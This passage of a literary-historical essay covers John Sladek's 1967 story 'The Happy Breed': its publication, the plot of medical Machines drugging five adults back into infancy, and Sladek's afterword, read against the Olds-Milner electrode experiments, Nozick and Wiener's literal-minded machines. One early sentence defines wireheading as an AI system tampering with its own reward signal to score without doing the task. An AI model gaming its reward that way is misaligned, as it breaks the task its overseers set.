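# John Sladek's "The Happy Breed" (1967)

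## John Sladek, Dangerous Visions and how the story was published

"The Happy Breed" is a science fiction short story by the American writer John Sladek (1937–2000). It first appeared in October 1967 in *Dangerous Visions*, an anthology of new stories that Harlan Ellison edited for Doubleday. In the story, people hand over medicine, and then nearly everything else, to a network of household machines called the Therapeutic Environment Machines. The Machines monitor, drug, entertain and restrain people to keep them healthy and happy. They treat any unhappiness they find, and by the start of 1989 the last five thinking adults have the minds of toddlers.

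The story is closely related to the idea now called wireheading. In its older sense, wireheading means stimulating the brain directly, for instance through an implanted electrode, so that a person feels pleasure whatever is going on in their life. AI researchers also use the word for a system that tampers with its own reward signal (the score it has learned to increase) to get a high score without doing the task. Sladek's Machines use drugs, music, comics and convenient new friends rather than electrodes. The electrode appears only in his afterword, as an example of perfect happiness for very little money.

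### Sladek's life and his machines

Sladek came from Waverly, Iowa. Ellison sketched his career up to then in the introduction to the story, which also appears in the paperback volume *Dangerous Visions 3* (1969). Sladek entered the University of Minnesota at nineteen and studied mechanical engineering, then English literature. He left to work as a technical writer, a bar waiter and a switchman on the Great Northern Railway. He hitchhiked through Europe, ended up in a soup line in Paris, worked as a draftsman in New York, and went back to Europe. Ellison attaches a serial number to almost every stage: student number, Social Security number, switchman's number, passport, British alien registration. The numbers are a joke about Sladek's "lousy head for figures", and they suit a story in which the Machines file each patient under a string of letters.

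In *Maps of Minnesota* (2001), David Langford, the British writer who edited Sladek's uncollected work, describes tracking down a run of *region*, a small Minneapolis magazine. According to its summer 1963 contributor note, Sladek, then 25, was working for the railroad after having "once lived in the physics building". He became a full-time freelance author and editor only in 1968, according to Fancyclopedia's *John Sladek*, so "The Happy Breed" dates from the years when he earned his living from other work.

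Sladek moved to England in 1966 and stayed until the mid-1980s. London was then the center of the New Wave, a loose movement of writers who wanted science fiction to take on the styles and subjects of modern literature. They gathered around *New Worlds*, a magazine edited by Michael Moorcock. Sladek shared a flat in Camden Town with two of its contributors, Thomas M. Disch and Pamela Zoline. The July 1967 issue of *New Worlds* included his story "1937 A.D.!", an installment of Disch's novel *Camp Concentration*, a piece by J. G. Ballard, and Zoline's "The Heat Death of the Universe".

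Critics disagree about whether that makes him a New Wave writer. John Clute, in the SF Encyclopedia's *Sladek, John T*, describes him as "becoming involved" in the movement. *The Steam-Driven Author* (2001), an essay on the website Fantastic Metropolis, calls his New Wave reputation unwarranted, and *John Sladek*, from his posthumous publisher Ansible Editions, calls him "uniquely uncategorizable". Nobody disputes that he associated with New Wave writers. The label does not help much with "The Happy Breed", since the story is a satire, told in chronological order, on a subject that science fiction had handled for decades.

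Sladek kept writing about machines and the people around them. In *The Reproductive System* (1968), his first science fiction novel, a self-copying device gets loose from a small American town, and swarms of metal boxes start to eat their way through the country. *Roderick* (1980) follows an innocent young robot through a world of people who are, as Langford wrote in a tribute after Sladek's death, more habit-ridden and less individual than he is. *Tik-Tok* (1983), its dark companion piece, is about a robot with defective "asimov circuits", a dig at Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey built-in laws against harming people. Tik-Tok murders as he pleases, confesses, and ends up acclaimed as Vice-President of the United States.

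Sladek remarked that machines seemed to be evolving toward a kind of humanity and "meeting humans on the way down". Fantastic Metropolis quotes the line in connection with his novel *The Müller-Fokker Effect* (1970), in which an accident transfers a man's character to computer tape. In "The Happy Breed", the people decline but no Machine becomes more human. The nearest things to robot characters are a lively mechanical dog and a chess player that chuckles and cheats to let its opponent win, both provided as company for a patient. Numbered units that draw blood and order supplies carry out most of the treatment.

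### What Ellison wanted

Ellison opened *Dangerous Visions* with a manifesto, telling readers that it was "more than a book" and, with luck, a revolution. Harlan Ellison Books' *Dangerous Visions (Doubleday, 1967)* reproduces part of this general introduction. Ellison wanted new forms, styles and challenges, and he wanted "to shake things up". The book ran to 165,000 words, and every story in it was new.

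In a 2002 foreword to the anniversary edition of *Dangerous Visions* (1967), Moorcock wrote that Ellison had challenged, cajoled and flattered his contributors into raising their standards, and had paid them so well that he exceeded the publisher's budget and spent his own money. Ellison admitted in 1969 that his efforts had only partly succeeded. Too many writers, he said, had not believed while he was assembling the anthology that they could really "pull out all the stops". He was then promoting a sequel that he promised would go further, so he had a reason to play down the first book a little.

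Few of the contributors to *Dangerous Visions* were revolutionaries. According to an essay in the magazine *Strange Horizons*, the Americans in the book were mostly safe, established names, such as Lester del Rey, Frederik Pohl, Poul Anderson and Fritz Leiber, whom readers could find in any science fiction magazine of the day. Sladek was one of the exceptions. By Ellison's account, "The Happy Breed" was the second of only two stories in the anthology that he bought from writers whose work he did not know.

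Ellison received "The Happy Breed" from Robert Mills, a literary agent who also represented him. Mills sent it with another Sladek story and a note that read, in full, "You'll like the way he thinks." Ellison took this as salesmanship and admired it. As a young man he had worked in a Times Square bookstore where the clerks called underselling "mush". He had used it for only two items in the shop, a steamy volume of case histories and a twelve-inch stiletto, because it worked only on goods that would sell themselves once the customer had a look. Ellison thought Mills knew the story was a winner. He called it "a helluva story" and did not name the other one.

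The anthology's format mattered more for this story than for most. Ellison wrote an introduction to each piece and had the authors add afterwords. Sladek used his for a short argument about pleasure, pain and literal-minded machines. Without it, a reader could take the story for a simple joke about robots and pills.

### Not his first published story

Sladek had published stories before "The Happy Breed", though short accounts often call it his first. In his 1967 introduction, Ellison lists *New Worlds*, *Escapade* and *Ellery Queen's Mystery Magazine* among the places that had already printed Sladek's work.

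Sladek's known publications start in 1963. The copies of *region* that Langford found contain some of his poems and a stream-of-consciousness extract from a novel that no bibliography had recorded. The fourth issue, from fall 1965, has a complete story, "Is There Death on Other Planets?", which Sladek revised heavily for the December 1966 *Ellery Queen's Mystery Magazine*, according to the notes in Ansible Editions' *New Maps*. *Bizarre!* published "The Way to a Man's Heart", written with Disch, in January 1966. In the same year, *Escapade* published another collaboration with Disch, about a giant hot dog, and *New Worlds* printed "The Poets of Millgrove, Iowa" in November. Two more stories appeared in *New Worlds* in July and September 1967, just before the anthology. Sladek therefore had at least six stories in print before "The Happy Breed", as well as two Gothic novels under the name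 Cassandra Knye, one of them written with Disch.

Bibliographers disagree slightly about which of these came first, but none lists "The Happy Breed" first. Clute gives "The Poets of Millgrove, Iowa" as the first solo story, which is right only if one excludes *region*, a mimeographed magazine with a tiny circulation.

The mistake may come from another of Clute's statements, that Sladek "began writing sf" with "The Happy Breed". That statement is about when he wrote the story, and a story can wait a year or two to appear in an anthology. It still does not quite fit with the 1965 story, which Langford describes as a spoof science fiction spy story. Either Sladek had written "The Happy Breed" by the fall of 1965, or Clute does not count the spoof. Ellison's introduction mentions that Sladek was living in England and had just finished *The Reproductive System*, which dates the introduction to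 1966 or 1967 but does not date the story. It is safest to say that "The Happy Breed" was probably among the first science fiction Sladek wrote, and that it was his first appearance in a book with a large American readership.

### Reprints

According to the contents list in Emory University's *Dangerous Visions*, the story starts on page 412 of the first edition and runs 21 pages. Two years later Berkley split the anthology into three paperbacks (Ellison called it "vivisected"), with "The Happy Breed" in the third. Author Wars' *The Happy Breed*, an index of editions, shows the same arrangement for a British paperback from Sphere.

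Sladek included the story in his first collection, *The Steam-Driven Boy and Other Strangers* (1973), as the fifth of 23 pieces, the last ten of which are parodies of other writers. It also appears in *The Best of John Sladek* (1981), an American selection from his first two collections. Ansible Editions' *John Sladek Bibliography* lists the contents of both books. The afterword appeared without the story in *New Maps* (2019), which collects Sladek's previously uncollected essays and reviews. Anyone who read the story in one of Sladek's own books would therefore have read it without his explanation.

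The anthology has been reissued several times, but sources disagree on whether it stayed in print between editions. Ellison boasted in 2002 that it had been in print continuously since 1967. The British publisher Orion Books advertises its Gollancz reissue, which Author Wars' *1967* dates to 2012, as the return of a book "unavailable for 15 years". An American edition had come out in 2002, so if Orion's figure is right, it can only refer to the British market. Orion's contents list includes "The Happy Breed".

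Blackstone published the most recent new edition, a paperback with a foreword by the comedian Patton Oswalt, on March 26, 2024. The retailer page Atomic Books' *Dangerous Visions* lists 33 stories by 32 authors, the same totals as in 1967, so Sladek's story is almost certainly still there. A special hardcover with Oswalt's foreword followed on February 3, 2026, according to Books N Things Warehouse's *Dangerous Visions*.

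### The title

The title comes from Shakespeare's *Richard II*. In Act 2, Scene 1, the dying John of Gaunt, the king's uncle, praises England with a long list of names, including "This happy breed of men, this little world". English audiences of the 1960s also knew the phrase from Noël Coward's play *This Happy Breed*, which David Lean had filmed in 1944. Sladek does not mention Shakespeare in his afterword, nor does Ellison in his introduction, so the only evidence for the link is the wording. But the phrase is so famous that Sladek, a former student of English literature, is unlikely to have chosen it by accident.

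The lines around the phrase fit the story surprisingly well. Just before it, Gaunt calls the island a fortress that nature has built "Against infection and the hand of war". Sladek's Machines protect people from both, since they disinfect everything and people have stopped killing each other. Gaunt uses "happy" mainly to mean fortunate, but in the story it means contented, and contentment is the only duty people have left. "Breed" is also literal in the story, because the Machines control all births.

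After praising England, Gaunt complains that the country, which used to conquer others, "Hath made a shameful conquest of itself." He means that the king has leased out the realm for money. In Sladek's version of 1985, nearly everyone in the United States wants to be a patient, the government gives in, and other nations follow.

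## How the machines treat the last five adults

### The handover

The Machines take power without a fight, beginning as a medical trial on which James Fairchild works as a psychiatrist. A depressed patient gets Ritalin, a stimulant, along with bouncy tunes and an unexpected visit from a dear friend. A manic or violent patient gets Thorazine, a strongly sedating drug, with sweet music, melancholy television and maybe a cool bath. Bored patients get excitement and frustrated ones something to break. James calls this spoon-feeding and complains to his superior, Dr. Brody, that "their environment is learning to deal with them" while the patients are not learning to cope with anything.

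Brody, who is having trouble with his wife and clearly envies the patients, answers that the devices have cured people, made them happy and made no mistakes, and asks whether James could do better. Neither James nor anyone else could. By ordinary medical standards Brody has the stronger argument, since doctors ought to use whatever treatment gets the best results. But the results he cites all concern how patients feel inside the new environment. James wanted to know how they would manage outside it, which nobody can test once the Machines are everywhere.

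The government takes over the network so that people of modest means can, in effect, have the country's top specialists on duty in their homes around the clock. The Machines move on to drug research, diet, farming and birth control, and some of their extensions claw through jungles to spy on witch doctors and collect new medicines. By 1985 they clearly run everything better than people do, and the government gives in. The only work left is "Happiness Jobs", which the Machines invent and keep free of difficult problems.

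The main action starts two years later. In the text Ellison printed, it has three parts, headed A.D. 1987, 1988 and 1989. Scenes with the patients alternate with terse treatment reports that the patients never see.

### Five patients in 1987

James no longer practices, because the Machines have taken all his patients. Over a martini at home, he tries to work out how he feels. He is not depressed, he reasons, so he must be happy. He also notices that if he broke the glass, its edges would not be sharp enough to cut his wrists. He gets rid of his guests, knowing he can dial FRIENDS for a new set, and keeps drinking alone. He pictures everyone's personality drifting down like a snowflake into one shapeless mound.

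When he lurches over for another drink, the button pricks his thumb. The wall analyzes his blood and serves him something that puts him to sleep. A unit called MED 8 calculates that his drinking has shortened his life expectancy by .0005 years, or a little over four hours. The later anniversary text of Ellison's anthology has .00005 years, or twenty-six minutes. MED 19, working from tapes of his behavior, raises his suicide index by fifteen points. The machines' response is out of proportion to either figure. A diagnostic machine X-rays his abdomen. A housekeeping machine destroys his orange cushions, sculpture, couch and carpet, and Queen Anne furniture fills the room while he sleeps. PHARMO 9 orders more antidepressants.

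Lloyd Young went through M.I.T. and worked as an engineer for twenty years before losing his job to automation in 1970. He drifted for ten years until the Machines rescued him, and now he has the Minnesota farm he always wanted. Silent tractors plow at night, an artificial tractor noise wakes him in the morning, and the kitchen door stays shut until he puts his shoes on. The Machines let him milk one cow a day, which they first tranquilize and shackle to a steel frame so that it cannot kick him. One morning, in a good mood, he lifts the pail to taste the warm milk. Something like a bolt of lightning knocks him down, the fall breaks his toe, and a green mist sedates him. MED 1 pumps his stomach, though he has probably swallowed nothing, and MED 19 recommends "therapeutic punishment".

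Sladek does not spell out the punishment. Lloyd wakes up to a week in bed, and a white-haired man on television offers his sympathy. The man admits the Machines were partly responsible for the injury, then tells Lloyd only he could have avoided it. Lloyd bears no grudge. He thinks people and animals kick you in the head, and his one complaint about the Machines is that they make him feel useless. Oddly, they have let him refuse a heart operation, as well as new eyes for his half-blind dog. So in 1987 a patient can still turn down major surgery but can't take a small risk just because he feels like it, even though the surgery presumably matters far more to his lifespan than a mouthful of milk.

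Professor David Wattleigh, in Southern California, resists more. He has had to give up his subject, nineteenth-century English literature, and then his pipe, his port, his lavish lunches and his morning swim. If he goes into his pool deeper than his chest, a resuscitator at the side clatters a warning. His library has been replaced by a vending machine that issues two pages a day of cheerful, bowdlerized Dickens, which depresses him. The dining room has tried to spoil his appetite by painting itself bilious yellow, playing raucous music and flashing portraits of naked fat people on its walls, but he outwits it each day.

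He also writes letters to an imaginary lady, Delphinia, complaining about the Machine as if it were a disobedient servant. The Machine blunts his pens and hides his paper. One day he goes in to lunch and instead of food finds a blonde woman named Helena Hershee, who got his name through FRIENDS and unzips her dress. MED 19 approves because the affair should weaken the "harmful delusion" of Delphinia. MED 8 expects him to lose enough weight in a year of it to add up to .12 year, about six weeks, to his life. Later he breaks off a letter because he cannot remember who wrote the old comedies in which master and servant change places. He tries more than a dozen names, from Dryden to Camus, until the ink runs out.

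Helena is also a patient. She used to be a judge, which comes out only when James asks her at a party what she did before the Machines. Her visit to Wattleigh matches the "dear friend" in James's old list of treatments, so the Machines are using one patient to treat another. Sladek never shows how they treated her, and the reader learns less about her than about any of the other four.

After finishing her best work, the painter Marya Katyovna tried to drown herself because she believed an artist should not outlive a masterpiece. The Machine pulled the drain, which is hard to object to. By the time of the party, though, she has not painted for a month, since her companion, the writer O. Henry Porter, went into the hospital. The Machine keeps drugging her. "I wish I could feel something for him, but They won't let me," she says brightly, with tears in her eyes.

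The five gather for the party at Marya's apartment. Wattleigh calls himself practically a champion at chess and offers Marya a rook or two as a head start. She beats him with the Fool's Mate, the shortest possible checkmate. He wins every night against a machine that cheats in his favor, so he couldn't have known how badly he plays. An ex-mathematician garbles Malthus ("Animals grow faster than vegetables") while Lloyd nods. James looks from one to the next and understands what has happened to them, though a few minutes earlier, when Marya asked whether he thought she was crazy, he told her that the Machine was always right.

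### Porter and the Mussulmen

Porter is the first to reach the end of the treatment. Until a few months before the opening scene, people considered him one of the few geniuses of the century. When he first appears, he is lying on James's couch with a smirk of "mystical bliss", speaking in hipster clichés twenty years out of date and advising everyone just to exist. James vaguely connects the change with Porter having lived with the Machines longer than most, and thinks his genius may have been connected to whatever they were curing. Porter can still be hurtful when he tries, and he calls James an old joke, but by the party he is a Mussulman.

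People have slang names for the inmates of the Hospital for the Asocial, including "zombies" on the West Coast. Wattleigh watches a pink-and-yellow striped ambulance come for the doctor next door, until his drapes close by themselves to spare him the sight. He thinks of the patients as the living dead, who need no houses, games or ink, only a little food through a vein.

Jim, as James is called by 1988, explains the term's origin to Marya and gets it roughly right. Prisoners in the Nazi concentration camps used *Muselmann*, an old German word for a Muslim, for fellow prisoners so starved and exhausted that they no longer responded to anything and had resigned themselves to death. Jim says they were called this because they seemed like Muslims or mystics, but the reason for this use is uncertain. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, wrote that he did not know why longtime prisoners used the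 word. Some scholars suggest that a prisoner too weak to stand looked like a man at prayer, and one survivor traced the term to the guards' ideas about Islamic fatalism.

The comparison is brutal and only partly holds. Sladek's Mussulmen, like the Muselmänner, are living people who have stopped responding to the world. But starvation and cruelty produced the Muselmänner, and camp doctors picked them out to be killed. The Machines reduce people to the same condition through comfort and medical attention, and then keep them alive. Jim still knows the history, but it no longer horrifies him. He trails off thinking of the Second World War as the good old days, when a man made his own rules.

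### Comics, a letter and a club

In 1988 Jim lives with Marya and reads *Hot Rod Komiks*, whose hero is also called Jim and has a girl called Marya. The Muzik, the household music system, imitates their voices in a ballad about a young man who robs a store to pay for his blind girlfriend's eye operation. Marya can see and Jim has no car, but they feel their love is a tragedy. Marya now draws dresses in crayon. Lloyd has a mechanical dog, a box of new toys and an edible pocket watch, and he finds everything "too easy, too soft". He wishes for something exciting, like the episode of *Farm Kartoons* in which Lloyd White stabs a villain with a pitchfork syringe for trying to break his Machine.

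The narration declines along with the adults. In 1987, when the narrator follows Wattleigh's thoughts, the sentences refer to Mephistopheles and the Hound of Heaven. A year later the narrator uses the spelling of the comics and songs, and Marya kisses Jim because he feels "lonesome and bloo". Wattleigh, now Dave, prints his last letter to Delphinia in capitals and tells her he has worked out why he feels bad: "YOU ARE REALLY MY MASHINE". His letters began as complaints to her about the Machine, but he now blames her for what the Machine has done, so by MED 19's standard his delusion has gone and the treatment has worked.

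The adults' hot rods, crushes and secret clubs are a stage of their treatment. An audit by MEDCENTRAL, the chief computer complex, shows that the Machines are deliberately taking stubborn abnormals back "through adolescence", because the only other fully satisfactory method involves shock therapy, which has its own medical drawbacks.

Then, in half a sentence, Sladek reports that an earthquake kills seventeen million patients in the Western hospital, about one in fifteen of North America's 250 million people. MEDCENTRAL moves the surviving patients east and tries to draw the remaining abnormals near the Eastern hospital as well. It raises the humidity and pressure around them to ".9 discomfort" and flashes subliminal pictures of New York on every surface. Before the reader learns this, Lloyd has already had the strange new thought of going to live in New York, and Dave has told Delphinia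 that he is going there for the parties.

Dave and Helena arrive by a transcontinental subway. On the way, Dave has seen car after car of Mussulmen, one of whom he describes as a skinny, hairless man folded up "in a bottle inside another bottle". Jim proposes a club to get rid of the Machines. He argues that they are illegal because the U.S. government, which installed them, no longer exists, but he has no plan beyond that. Helena agrees with everything and paints her toenails. Dave and Marya quarrel about how a pawn moves, and Lloyd taps his foot to music that has stopped.

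Most of the club seem not to know that their minds are going, and the blog post *"The Happy Breed" (1967)* (2019) finds the tragedy in this. Jim, however, does know. He tells the club that they all used to have good jobs and be smart, and "Now we're all getting dumb." He suspects drugs, or possibly an X-ray. The Machines don't silence him, and they hardly need to, since he can no longer think the problem through and his friends can no longer pay attention.

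### How the norm moves

In all these treatments, the Machines measure something about a patient, compare it with the norm, and act to close the gap. Sladek never explains who or what sets the norm. The best clue is a sentence in the 1988 audit, which records that the norm has "shifted once more toward the asocial" and that the two big hospitals show "90.2 per cent adult admissions". MEDCENTRAL most likely takes its norm from the current population, so each person admitted to hospital lowers the norm a little.

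Suppose, for illustration, that a capable adult scores 100 and a hospitalized one scores 0, and that the audit's figure means 90.2 percent of all adults are in the hospital. (It could also mean that adults make up 90.2 percent of admissions.) Out of 1,000 adults, 902 then score 0 and 98 score 100. The average is 9.8, and the median (the middle score) is 0. A Mussulman is 9.8 points from the average and exactly on the median. Jim is 90.2 points from the average and 100 from the median. If the Machines correct any large departure from the norm, in either direction, they would treat Jim rather than the Mussulman.

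The same rule would have had the opposite effect at the start. With only 10 percent of adults in the hospital, the average is 90 and the median 100, so the sick stand out and the Machines would try to bring them up to the norm. The effect reverses when half the adults are in the hospital. A moving norm therefore cannot explain how the decline began. The first half must have been hospitalized for another reason, and the 1987 scenes show it. People had drugs for every bad mood and no difficulty left in their day.

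If the norm had been fixed at 100 from the first trials, the 1988 audit would have shown a disaster, with nine adults in ten 100 points short. The Machines would have been trying to revive the Mussulmen and leaving capable adults alone. But a fixed norm would have saved the patients only if it covered the right things. Apart from head counts, the Machines' reports give figures for years of life, a suicide index and a level of discomfort, but no unit reports a score for pleasure. Until an earthquake struck, a man lying still in a bottle would do well on all three measures.

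### The nursery

By the last part, Jim is Jimmy, Marya is Mary, Dave is Davie and Lloyd is Loy-Loy. Only Helena keeps her name. The blog post *"The Happy Breed" (1967)* interprets the narrator's use of these baby names as contemptuous. But the narrator also uses baby grammar outside dialogue, describing "a Egg Machine that tooked the eggs out of their shells". The narrator seems to have regressed with the patients rather than to be sneering at them, and no adult voice is left to describe what is happening.

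Traces of their adult selves remain. The former engineer builds a house of blocks and cannot say why the window is smaller than the house. The painter has an idea she cannot put into words, so she draws Mommy Machine and Daddy Machine. The judge bangs pegs with a wooden hammer, which may be all that is left of her gavel. Davie lines up his chessmen two by two, wants them three by three, cannot manage it and cries. Jimmy has a good idea and nobody will listen, just as nobody listened to his plan for the club. He keeps laughing at his memory of the machine that put the eggs into plastic things, without knowing why it is funny, though a reader who remembers the men in bottles can guess. Then a Machine puts something in Davie's mouth, the others all want one, somebody screams, and the sentence breaks off.

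The final report has the same flat, official style as the earlier ones. It records that the last five abnormals "had been cured", with all their physical and mental functions "reduced to the norm". Their records pass to UTERINE SUPPLY, which logs them in on the first day of 1989, less than two years after the martinis in James's apartment. The treatment has already taken the adults back through adolescence and the nursery, and the department's name indicates that the next stage is the womb, in the form of a bottle with a hairless body folded up inside it.

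MEDCENTRAL agrees on the time and switches itself off. Sladek gives no reason, but the way the Machines work suggests that it switches off because no patient differs from the norm any longer, so it has nothing to correct. UTERINE SUPPLY presumably goes on feeding the patients.

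## Sladek's afterword on pleasure, pain and literal-minded machines

Sladek's afterword runs to about 600 words and makes an argument in four steps. Sladek argues first that a world without pain would also lack personality and thought. Perfect happiness would still be easy to get, he says, since an electrode in the brain might supply it. A machine asked for such things will grant the request literally. People then cannot just put the machine away, because anyone who takes up a tool loses the freedom to do without it. Sladek supports these claims with a play, some fairy tales, Freud and a joke, which is thin evidence for such broad claims. Later philosophy and science make it possible to test them.

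### The Horrible Utopia

Sladek used the name "Horrible Utopia" for a society that gets rid of something bad and loses personality along with it. His model was *The Bald Soprano*, Eugène Ionesco's 1950 play, in which two English couples talk in banal phrasebook sentences. Mr. and Mrs. Martin work out from their addresses that they must be married, and every member of one family is named Bobby Watson. At the end the play starts again, with the Martins speaking the lines of their hosts, the Smiths. Sladek saw the play as a picture of a world without evil and set out to write about a world without pain. In the afterword that Ellison printed, he argues that in both worlds "preference and choice are meaningless", personality blurs, and thinking "becomes superfluous and disappears".

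Ionesco explained the play differently. In a 1958 essay he wrote that the Smiths and Martins cannot talk because they cannot think, and cannot think because nothing moves them anymore, so any of them could be anybody. These symptoms are very close to the ones Sladek lists, but Ionesco blames conformity and a lack of feeling rather than a lack of evil, and his couples end up screaming at each other.

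One objection to the claim about preference is that people can prefer a greater pleasure to a lesser one. Suppose someone rates a trip to the dentist at –5, an evening of television at 1 and dinner with a friend at 4. If every score rises by 10, they become 5, 11 and 14. Nothing is unpleasant any more, but dinner still scores 3 more than television and 9 more than the dentist. People can choose between options as long as the scores differ, and raising them all equally doesn't change the differences. Preference becomes pointless only if every option scores the same, for instance because people are at the maximum whatever they do. Sladek conflates the two cases when he moves from a world without pain to "perfect happiness".

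The British philosopher David Pearce has built a program on this distinction. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life and replace it with "gradients of bliss". People would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but they would always feel better than neutral. Pearce rejects uniform bliss because people who felt equally wonderful whatever happened would have no motive to correct a mistake or look after a child, and Sladek might have agreed.

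The difficult question for Pearce is whether a drop from 90 to 70 could protect people as pain does without feeling bad. A drop urgent enough to make someone snatch a hand off a stove may just be pain under a new name. Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher whom geneticists described in 2019, provides a little evidence. She has a rare genetic makeup and has felt almost no pain or anxiety in her life. She held down a demanding job, raised a family and plainly has preferences. She also burns her arms on the oven and sometimes notices only when she smells burning. One woman living among people who feel pain normally can't show what a painless society would be like, but her case is hard to reconcile with Sladek's belief that the loss of personality is "inevitable".

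The story is also odd evidence for his claim, because its patients are unhappy for as long as they can think, and Davie still cries in the nursery. They lose their minds because the Machines drug them and make them regress through childhood, not because they no longer feel pain.

A more modest version of the idea holds up better. Sladek then says that we can gain perfect security from disease, accident and disaster only "at the cost of contact with our environment". We would become "etherized", like the patient in T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock", which Sladek takes to mean both numb and unreal. In this version, the damage comes from removing consequences, of which pain is only one kind. Wattleigh, for example, lacks defeats rather than pain, because his chess machine lets him win.

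### The electrode

Sladek writes, "There is, after all, a pleasure center in everyone's head". An electrode planted there could presumably make a person perfectly happy "on a dime's worth of electricity a day".

The idea goes back to an accident at McGill University in Montreal. The psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner had planned to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, according to Olds's own account in HedWeb's *James Olds*. Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open enclosure and pressed a button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999).

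The next step was to let rats work the current themselves. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported on fifteen rats with electrodes in various parts of the brain. Each rat had a box with a lever that delivered a brief current, which the experimenters disconnected part of the time for comparison. They counted a rat as responding while it pressed at least once every thirty seconds. The strongest results came from the septal area, near the middle of the brain. Rats with electrodes there spent 75 to 92 percent of the time responding with the current on, and 6 to 21 percent with it off (figures also given in SimpleStudy's study notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*). In similar later tests, rats pressed a pedal that gave no current about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by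 accident, and pressed it 200 times or more if it gave them current.

Sladek's price was, if anything, too high. A current like the one Olds used, about 100 microamperes at up to five volts, uses up to about half a milliwatt. Electricity cost American households a little over two cents per kilowatt-hour in 1967, so a dime would have kept one electrode running continuously for about a thousand years.

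It is unclear whether the rats were happy. Olds later wrote that many researchers considered these brain regions the counterparts of the "good things of life", but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge came to doubt this. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so experimenters can judge whether a rat likes a taste separately from how hard it works to get it. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat greedily by stimulating the hypothalamus. The rats' faces showed no extra liking for the taste and, if anything, more disgust. Berridge and his colleagues concluded that such stimulation can produce "wanting" without much "liking". They interpreted the best-known human case the same way. In the early 1970s, a patient of the psychiatrist Robert Heath pressed a button as many as 1,500 times in three hours. Heath reported that the man felt pleasure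 and warmth, but also compulsion.

If Berridge is right, Sladek's electrode might produce a craving rather than perfect happiness. Sladek did write "presumably", and his point depends only on cheap, constant pleasure being possible. But the rats are a poor match for his Horrible Utopia because they still had one overwhelming preference, which is frightening in a different way from having none. In a 1965 experiment, some chose the lever over food during the only hour each day when they could eat, and starved.

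In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), seven years after Sladek, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether pleasure is enough. His experience machine uses electrodes to simulate any life people choose while they float in a tank, believing it is real. Nozick expected readers to refuse. He argued that we want to do things, not only experience doing them, and that we want to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone in a tank is "an indeterminate blob". Sladek's blurred personalities, folded up in bottles, come close to that description. But Nozick's argument is stronger than Sladek's because it does not depend on pleasure destroying the ability to choose. It implies that even a user with a rich and varied inner life would be missing something.

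The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine partly because they dislike change. For a 2010 paper, he surveyed American students, telling them that they were already in the machine by mistake and could leave. When he said their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay. When he told them nothing about it, 46 percent stayed, and when he said they were rich artists in Monaco, 50 percent did. The last two results don't fit the view that people value reality above all else, since most students would then have left, or the view that they value only pleasure, since hardly anyone content with their life would have. The percentages alone are weak evidence, because the students were only answering a questionnaire and some may have doubted the story. But people's attachment to the life they already have is very relevant to Sladek, because nobody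 in "The Happy Breed" ever stands outside the machine and decides whether to get in.

### The genie

Sladek calls the power behind his anesthetic world "the Slave of the Pushbutton", a genie that "will give us exactly what we ask, no more and no less". He credits the comparison to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

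Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed out that magic in stories tends to be literal-minded and warned that machines could cause the same trouble. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

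Four years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote more sharply that magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He argued that a machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if that exterminates its own side, unless the programmer includes survival in the definition of winning. The book also mentions the Slave of the Lamp, a perfect servant who never asks for a day off or questions his master's morals. Sladek doesn't say which of Wiener's works he had read, but "Slave of the Pushbutton" sounds like a play on that passage.

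The wishes in the old stories go wrong in different ways. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener retells in both works, a couple use a charm to wish for £200. They get it as compensation from the factory where their son has just died in an accident, because they left out a condition too obvious to mention. The sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's poem asks for the right thing, a broom that fetches water, but cannot remember the spell that stops it. Semele, a mortal woman in classical myth, asks Jove to make love to her as he would to a goddess. His lightning kills her, because she did not know what her words meant. Sladek adds H. G. Wells's dull clerk who stops the earth from turning, and a Lenny Bruce joke in which a druggist leaves a genie in charge of the store and the first customer says, "Make me a chocolate malted", which the genie takes literally.

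"The Happy Breed" fits this pattern only in part. The handover fits well, because people ask for health and happiness, get machines that pursue both constantly, and never specify that they also want to keep their minds. The later part fits badly. By 1988 the Machines are treating people for differing from a norm that has sunk with the population, which no one asked for. They also change the meaning of "cured", whereas a literal-minded genie would stick to the words of the wish, and they don't reliably make their patients happy. Sladek's image could still fit if the original instruction was to make everyone normal, with "normal" meaning average, but he never shows anyone giving that instruction.

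The story also has a danger that the fairy tales lack. Wiener thought that people usually get what they want by feedback, comparing each stage with what they had hoped for and turning back if necessary. He feared machines that nobody could inspect until the end. Sladek's patients have years to look, and James sees what is happening in 1987 and again in 1988. They fail to turn back because the treatment wears away the judgment they would need, whereas Goethe's apprentice knows that he is drowning.

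Sladek does not resolve whether the trouble lies in the wording of the wish or in the wish itself. If the wording is at fault, people could ask for health with their wits and freedom intact. But no wording will help if freedom from pain destroys personality by its nature, as he argued at the start. He seems to hold the second view, since he goes on to say that anyone who really wants health, security and freedom from pain must give up individuality in exchange. On that view, the wish is a mistake even though the genie understands it correctly.

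### Tools, doctors and lost skills

Sladek finishes with an anecdote about a professor at the University of Minnesota who was late with his grades. After several calls from the department secretary, a clerk from the administration rang and said in exasperation, "But, Professor, the machines are waiting!"

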